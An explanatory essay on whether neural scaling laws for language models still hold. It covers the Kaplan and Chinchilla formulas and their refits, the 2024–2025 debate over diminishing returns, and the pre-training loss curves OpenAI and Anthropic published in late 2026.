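# Whether neural scaling laws still hold, and what the move to inference compute means for AI forecasts

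## What neural scaling laws claim

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. The best-known ones concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. To find such a law, researchers train many small models, measure the error of each and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to estimate the error of a much larger model. Since 2020, AI companies have used these curves to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters have used them to estimate future AI progress. From 2024, many people argued that the laws had stopped holding, while developers turned to other ways of using computation. That argument is hard to judge without first defining "scaling laws hold", which can mean at least three different things.

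### Pre-training and loss

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. Tokens are short words or pieces of words. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a large model has many billions of them. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers call the result, before any later training, the base model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that the whole process takes.

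Loss measures how badly the model predicts. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) computes it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each true next token, then averaging the results. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Had the model given the middle token 0.2 instead of 0.1, the loss would have been 0.84. A true token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds more the closer its probability was to zero. Loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, about 2.9 in the first example, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

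Even a perfect model would have some loss on ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. The loss above that minimum is called the reducible loss, and most of the calculations below concern it. Loss figures also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and on which text is used for testing, so we can't tell which model is better from a loss of 1.9 reported by one laboratory and 1.8 by another.

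### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither of the other two quantities held a model back, its loss L followed a simple formula in the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the training compute C:

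- L = (N₀/N)^0.076
- L = (D₀/D)^0.095
- L = (C₀/C)^0.050

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants. Each formula is a power law, so multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. It seemed that building a larger model of the same kind was enough to get a better one.

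These formulas have no floor, so with enough compute they would take the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must level off before then. They estimated where from the point at which their compute and data formulas contradict each other, which is at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7. They allowed for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The compute estimate is not far above what DeepMind used to train Gopher, its large model of 2021.

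Kaplan and colleagues found that as the compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

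### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question of the split at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with the floor built in:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have on this text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

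Training compute, C, depends on both the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text. The compute-optimal split between N and D gives the lowest loss for that budget.

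Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for a given compute budget, C, in three ways. They followed models of fixed size through training runs of different lengths, compared models of many sizes at nine fixed budgets, and minimised the formula above. They found that the best size grows as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, respectively. All three are close to a square root, so a model with twice the parameters should be trained on about twice the tokens. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter, and by that standard the large models of the day were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

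To test the claim, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). Under the formula, the smaller size raises the size penalty from 0.05 to 0.09, but the extra data lowers the data penalty from 0.22 to 0.14, so the predicted loss drops from 1.97 to 1.92. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Some of that gain may come from Chinchilla's newer optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, which Hoffmann and colleagues found lowers loss by itself. They also had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

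The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio minimises loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use will therefore train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio implies. The model's loss will be higher than the minimum possible for its training budget, but this is not evidence against the scaling law, because the developer accepted the higher loss to reduce running costs.

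### Why the two papers disagreed

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 lead to very different model sizes once budgets grow a thousandfold. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for every run, so losses measured partway through were worse than they would have been in a run planned to stop there.

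Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan's team had left embedding parameters out of its model sizes. These parameters form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and they are a negligible share of a large model but a substantial share of a small one. By Pearce and Song's fit, a model with 10 million other parameters has about another 10 million in its embeddings. As small models grow, the embedding share shrinks, so the count without embeddings rises faster than the true total, and the exponent comes out too high.

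Pearce and Song checked this by using the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, then counting parameters Kaplan's way. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which fitted constants they used. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's type of learning-rate schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

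Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 experiments on two datasets. They traced the gap to uncounted compute in the model's last layer, a warm-up phase that was too long for small models, and optimiser settings that were not tuned for each scale. With those corrected, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's. The disagreement over how to split compute is therefore mostly settled, and it was never about whether loss falls predictably. It does show how much a choice about counting compute in small models can distort a forecast for large ones.

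### What the refit changed

The original fit of the Chinchilla formula also had a fault. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a published scatter plot by reading each dot's position and colour. They fitted the same formula to 240 runs and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

Two mistakes account for the difference. The original paper printed β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens that rounding shifts the data penalty by about 13%. More seriously, the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, because the team had averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this second mistake, which also explains the paper's strangely narrow error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that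 error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The refit removed an inconsistency in how to split compute between parameters and training tokens. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the other two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20. The refit is less encouraging for long-range prediction, because the estimated loss floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the individual constants are imprecise. The standard error on B, for example, is 1293, more than half the estimate.

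### What ten times the compute buys

When a developer splits compute optimally, the size penalty and the data penalty shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). Under the original Chinchilla fit, γ is 0.155, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss (10^−0.155 ≈ 0.70), and halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.155)). Under the refit, γ is 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about 34%, and halving takes about 49 times the compute.

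The table applies both fits to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP and to multiples of it, always with the optimal split.

| Training compute | Original fit: reducible loss | Original fit: total loss | Refit: reducible loss | Refit: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's budget | 0.225 | 1.92 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| 10 times | 0.158 | 1.85 | 0.104 | 1.92 |
| 100 times | 0.110 | 1.80 | 0.069 | 1.89 |
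| 1,000 times | 0.077 | 1.77 | 0.046 | 1.86 |

In the column for total loss under the original fit, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07, the next by 0.05 and the third by 0.03, though each step costs ten times as much as the one before. Diminishing returns are part of the law, as Kaplan and colleagues said in 2020, so a flattening curve is not evidence that scaling is failing. A loss above the curve given by the formula would be evidence against the law.

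The refit's floor, 1.82, is also higher than the loss of 1.80 that the original fit predicts at 100 times Gopher's budget. The two fits use the same formula and much the same experiments, and both describe those runs well, yet they disagree about whether a loss of 1.80 is possible. The data can't support extrapolating the total loss that far.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that the returns to compute are poor. Under Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the total loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. The essay adds that Chinchilla makes the returns look worse, because its curve bends away from a straight line even on logarithmic axes, and concludes that the laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling". The arithmetic is right, but some of the bend comes from the loss floor, E. Subtracting E gives a power law again, with a larger exponent.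 Whether total loss or distance from the floor is the better measure depends on whether the last few hundredths above the floor matter in use. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that they do, and that distance from the floor would be more meaningful. The formula cannot settle this because it has no term for usefulness.

Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the compute needed to reduce loss in practice depends on efficiency as well as the scaling exponent. A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. Researchers call such gains algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain.

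### Three things "scaling laws hold" can mean

The narrowest claim is that if the model design, data mix and training method stay the same, small runs can be used to predict the loss of a run with more compute. The model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, from the open research project Marin, reports a strict test of this claim. Marin fitted a law to small models and registered a forecast for a run with 300 times the compute, which used 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10^23 FLOP. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. That figure somewhat overstates the forecast's accuracy, because most of any total loss is a floor that scaling cannot reduce. If the floor is similar to Chinchilla's, the error was between 1% and 2% of the reducible loss, which is still very good. The run was also small by commercial standards, with about 1/200 of the compute that Forethought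 gives for GPT-4.

This claim would fail if larger runs on an unchanged recipe kept ending with higher loss than forecast. A single miss would prove little, because choices about training set-up and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly, as *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found in a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers. The formula can also be improved. On one full grid of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) reports an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.998 for a formula that combines elements of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's, against 0.995 for Chinchilla's. On an L-shaped selection from that grid, the figures are 0.995 and 0.954. The Chinchilla runs saw less than one full pass of their data, so Chinchilla's law doesn't cover what happens when fresh text runs short.

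A broader claim is that the best models' loss keeps falling over the years, while training recipes and budgets keep changing. OpenAI has published a chart of its base models' loss on unseen code by date, and Raschka remarked that he would still love to see it with training compute on the axis. Without that axis, the chart can show progress but cannot be used to test a Chinchilla-style curve. The broader claim would fail if successive base models stopped improving on the same unseen text. That could happen even if every fixed-recipe curve still held, for instance if developers stopped raising their budgets. Better methods could also keep the loss falling after an old recipe's curve stopped holding.

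The broadest claim, and the one most people have in mind, is that new models will keep becoming more capable, meaning that they do more of what their users want. Capability depends only partly on loss. Pre-training is followed by post-training, which covers all later training. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A reasoning model is one that has learned through reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers. This working uses inference compute, the computation a finished model uses on a task when someone runs it. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe using more inference compute per answer as a form of scaling separate from training.

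Two measures of capability recur in the debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmark scores into one number per model. It uses item response theory, which places models and tests on a common scale of difficulty. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that a model therefore need not take every test to get a score. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

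If the capability claim failed, several generations of models would get about the same scores on tests that still had room for improvement. Rising scores are weaker evidence that the claim holds, because they can have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began to climb faster at roughly the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning took hold. Pre-training may still have been improving as predicted, or it may have stalled while other kinds of training more than made up for it. The faster rise fits both explanations equally well, and only measurements of loss can distinguish them.

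## The 2024–2025 debate over diminishing returns

The argument that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile improvements became widespread in November 2024. It began with anonymous employees' impressions of unreleased models, not with measurements of loss.

### The reports of November 2024

The first report was The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, about Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing as a successor to GPT-4. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI staff said that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* relayed that Orion was also not reliably better at coding.

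*Trouble ahead?* (2024), a Bloomberg article reprinted by TechCentral, reported similar disappointment at two other companies. Three people told Bloomberg that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. One person said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor on evaluations, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that week that scaling laws were "empirical regularities", not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

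The accounts compared models with what insiders had hoped for, and those hopes may have been too high. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, whereas GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much as GPT-3. Under either Chinchilla fit, a tenfold increase in compute after a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only a quarter to a third as much. Anyone expecting a second improvement of the same size would have been disappointed even if the scaling law had held exactly. The complaint about Claude 3.5 Opus is harder to explain this way, because it already allowed for the model's size. But it concerned evaluation scores, so it can't show whether the loss differed from what the scaling law predicted.

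### Sutskever's two claims

Ilya Sutskever's view carried unusual weight because he had been an early advocate of scaling. He co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. That November he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). A month later he told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He said computing power keeps growing while data does not, "because we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He compared training data to fossil fuel (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*).

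In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the interview *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said companies had liked scaling because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. He said compute was now so large that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that the field would have to look for new ideas again.

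Another reason he gave for doubt was that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but has a less successful career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. The Decoder (2025) later added his clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

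The 2024 claim was that pre-training results had plateaued. If so, larger base models would stop improving, and measurements of loss could show that. The 2025 claim, that models generalise poorly, needs a different test. Scaling laws predict loss on text like the training text, so models could still generalise poorly even if loss fell exactly as predicted.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it the company's largest and best model for chat, but gave no parameter count. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that outside experts guessed it had four or five trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had meant the model, code-named Orion, to be GPT-5, and that it had never shown the across-the-board improvement expected of GPT-5.

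OpenAI's own results explain much of GPT-4.5's reception. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model from 2024, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
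| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with the largest gains in factual knowledge and mathematics. But a far cheaper reasoning model easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and repairing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that GPT-4.5 would not "crush benchmarks". OpenAI first wrote in the technical paper that the model was "not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours.

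GPT-4.5's price made the comparison worse. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, while input to GPT-4.1 or o3, which OpenAI later recommended instead, cost $2 per million tokens. In April 2025 OpenAI told developers that on 14 July it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model would remain available in ChatGPT. A company can withdraw a model because it costs too much to run, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4.5 is in fact the exception to a nearly flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's later chart of base-model loss.

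GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and reversed the pattern of ever-larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's, although the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, GPT-5 was not a test of larger pre-training.

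Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, much of it for experiments.

### The case that returns had run out

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, had argued since April 2024 that they were reaching diminishing returns. GPT-4.5, which he labelled "a nothing burger", seemed to support his argument, because OpenAI had as much experience with large training runs as anyone, yet its largest model did worse than a small one on the tasks that developers cared about most.

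Other companies had similar trouble. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet it was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI observes that Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best competing models either. Counting Claude 3.5 Opus, four companies had now each had a disappointing run, which suggests a common cause rather than bad luck.

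Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who previously led Cohere's research lab, pointed out that some small recent models outperform much larger older ones. This is strong evidence against using size or training compute as a measure of capability, but weaker evidence that scaling has stopped. The newer models also had better data and training methods, and larger models trained the same way might do better still. To show that returns had run out, researchers would have to compare small and large models trained on the same data with the same methods.

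The blogger tmychow tried a similar comparison using Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta had released eight text models in the family within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so differences in method between them should be fairly small. tmychow fitted a line to their pre-training compute and benchmark scores, then extended it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute. GPT-4.5 met or beat the predicted scores, which is evidence against the idea that it was a failed run. But OpenAI had newer post-training methods than Meta had used, and these alone could have raised GPT-4.5's scores.

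### The case for a pause

Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" but on hold until reasoning reached log-linear returns, where each tenfold increase in compute brings about the same gain. Pre-training had long been at that stage, while training models to reason was new and its first gains took far less compute. A company with a limited budget would therefore pursue those gains first, and return to larger pre-training runs once improving reasoning had become just as expensive.

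Google's account of Gemini 3, in November 2025, was the most direct challenge to the sceptics. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, attributed the model's large improvement over Gemini 2.5 to both better pre-training and better post-training, and said he saw no wall ahead. Sutskever conceded in his interview that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training, though he was going by what people wrote online. Google gave no loss or compute figures. Better pre-training could mean a larger run, better data or a better method, and only a larger run would have tested the scaling law.

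### Five explanations and what they predicted

If the scaling law itself had broken, large runs would have ended with a higher loss than small runs implied, and the gap should have grown with the size of the run. More chips would then have been of little use in 2026, and loss on unseen text should have stayed near its 2025 level until someone found a new training recipe. Evidence from small runs could not rule this out, since Marin's accurate forecast was for a run with about 1/2,500 of the compute that tmychow's estimate implies for GPT-4.5. But in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Whether it fell along the old curve depends on how much compute the new models used.

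Sutskever's explanation in 2024 was a shortage of good text, which would have slowed progress even if the Chinchilla scaling law still held. When the number of tokens is fixed, a developer can still reduce the law's size penalty by training a larger model, but not its data penalty, so each increase in compute improves the model less. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion was weak at coding partly because there was too little code to train on. If a lack of data was the main obstacle, new data centres alone would have done little in 2026. Progress should have depended on new sources of data, such as text generated by other models, and should have come first to companies that had them. Every company draws on the same internet, so Google's large pre-training gain in 2025 counts against the strongest version of this explanation.

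A shortage of data-centre capacity is the easiest explanation to quantify. Another hundredfold increase in training compute after GPT-4 would have needed on the order of 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run models) at the start of 2025, and that such a run would take at least 200,000 of them and likely more. The run would have used about half the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years would require a company to expand its capacity tenfold each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic.

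The shortage was partly due to OpenAI's priorities, since Epoch AI also found that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. On this account, larger runs should have resumed as sites such as OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, opened, though You expected no run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. A run of that size would use about four times the compute tmychow estimated for GPT-4.5, which would reduce the reducible loss by only about a fifth under either Chinchilla fit. A much larger fall in 2026 would have to come partly from better data or methods.

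Engineering failures could also explain the slump. Hu and Tong reported that runs on hundreds of chips are prone to hardware faults, that power shortages had interrupted some runs, and that researchers may not know how good a model is until its run ends, which can take several months. A mistake in the training recipe could therefore waste most of a year. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" its way to a result with Grok. If such failures were the main cause, recovery should have been sudden and uneven across companies. A company that corrected its mistake could have lowered its loss sharply without using more compute, while a rival with a sound recipe would not have slumped at all.

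The remaining explanation is that reasoning methods improved performance more per dollar than further pre-training. Until late 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The new methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training, with the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark, but even a threefold saving would have been a strong reason to switch. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and time, and Anthropic was already ahead at coding.

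Scaling post-training instead of pre-training saves compute only briefly. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites, it matches pre-training in eight months. After that, each further increase takes as much compute as a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. tmychow argues that running costs also favor larger models, because a larger model that needs fewer reasoning tokens can eventually be cheaper to serve.

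Both explanations, a shortage of chips and the low price of improving reasoning, implied that pre-training would grow again, but under different conditions. A shortage would have eased when the new data centres opened, so larger runs should have begun right away, even while reasoning was still improving cheaply. If price was the constraint, companies with spare chips should have kept putting them into reinforcement learning until its returns fell.

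## Measured pre-training loss from GPT-3.5 to late 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders could not check these explanations against measurements, because the leading companies kept the loss of their base models secret. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Jared Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. They were debating whether companies should use loss to set limits on AI development, but their figures are also direct evidence on whether pre-training had stalled.

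### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI took its test text from its own codebase and kept it out of training. Pachocki reports the loss on this text for 13 base models, before any post-training. He gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says OpenAI has since got below 0.8. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both posts, lists more exact values for several later models.

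| Model | Released | Loss | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 1.30 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 1.26 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 1.30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 1.10 |
| Internal model of November 2026 | no | 0.732 | 1.06 |

The last column is based on Pachocki's description of pre-training as training a compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, using fewer bits for tokens the model rated more likely. The average number of bits per token is the loss divided by 0.693. The same code would take up about 23% less space using GPT-6.2 Astra's predictions than using GPT-3.5's, provided both models split it into the same tokens.

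Measured pre-training loss hardly fell for more than two years after GPT-4. OpenAI released o3 25 months after GPT-4, and the loss of its base model was only 0.008 lower than GPT-4's. Mowshowitz extends this period of little change to GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Sutskever's 2024 claim that pre-training results had plateaued fits these models.

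The flat stretch in measured loss doesn't show that larger training runs had stopped working, because OpenAI released few models from such runs. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which is expected if Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. Much of the flat stretch would then be repeated measurements of one base model.

GPT-4.5 came from a much larger pre-training run, OpenAI's biggest of the period, and was the company's best base model. Its loss was 0.034 below GPT-4's, about four times the improvement from GPT-4 to o3. Mowshowitz thinks improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and reads GPT-5.5 as scoring about the same as GPT-4.5. If so, some of the progress in 2026 only recovered a level that OpenAI had already reached in February 2025.

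Pachocki also says that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese account of his post. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the staff's Slack threads. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He also thinks a similarly rapid series of advances in pre-training itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

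The link between 0.76 and mathematics was noticed only afterwards, and only in one company's models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The next forecast will be hard to check for the same reason. 虎嗅网 notes that nobody knows which abilities would appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and that today's tests may not cover them.

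Pachocki also wrote that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working, does not reduce the perplexity the model achieves, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The curve's fall in 2026 is therefore not a side effect of models reasoning for longer.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's figures begin with Claude 1, which came out in the same month as GPT-4. They include three internal models that Anthropic had not released. The values below come from 机器之心, which in one place dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September, although Anthropic released it on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

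| Date | Released model | Loss | Internal model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 0.238 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 0.231 |
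| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 0.225 |

Three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic also had the same loss, although each was more capable than the one before.

*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 therefore does not make it a better predictor than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761. One company's code may be more repetitive than the other's, which would lower every model's loss on it. A constant difference of that kind cancels out when we compare how much the losses fell.

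Even slopes may not be directly comparable, because the companies may average loss over different units. A loss per character is smaller than a loss per token, and so is its yearly fall. Percentage falls don't depend on the unit, but they bring back the problem of the unknown floor. From March 2023 to November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 16%, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and that of Anthropic's fell by 24%, from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic probably had easier gains to make at the start, since Claude 1 was weaker than GPT-4.

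OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in when their losses fell than in how much they fell. Nearly all of OpenAI's fall came in 2026, whereas Anthropic's was spread over the whole period. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2.

机器之心 nonetheless says Anthropic's curve steepened sharply in 2026, and the internal models are the best evidence for that. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, the loss fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly double the earlier rate. But this compares a released model with an unreleased one, and companies have models for some time before they release them. Anthropic's internal model of August already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, released in November. Among the internal models alone, the loss fell by 0.013 in three months, which is fast, but three points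 from one summer and autumn can't establish a trend.

### METR's two-line fit

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the OpenAI figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two connected straight lines, choosing the slopes and the date where the lines meet to match the points as closely as possible. They left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR estimates that the decline sped up by a factor of between 4 and 10.

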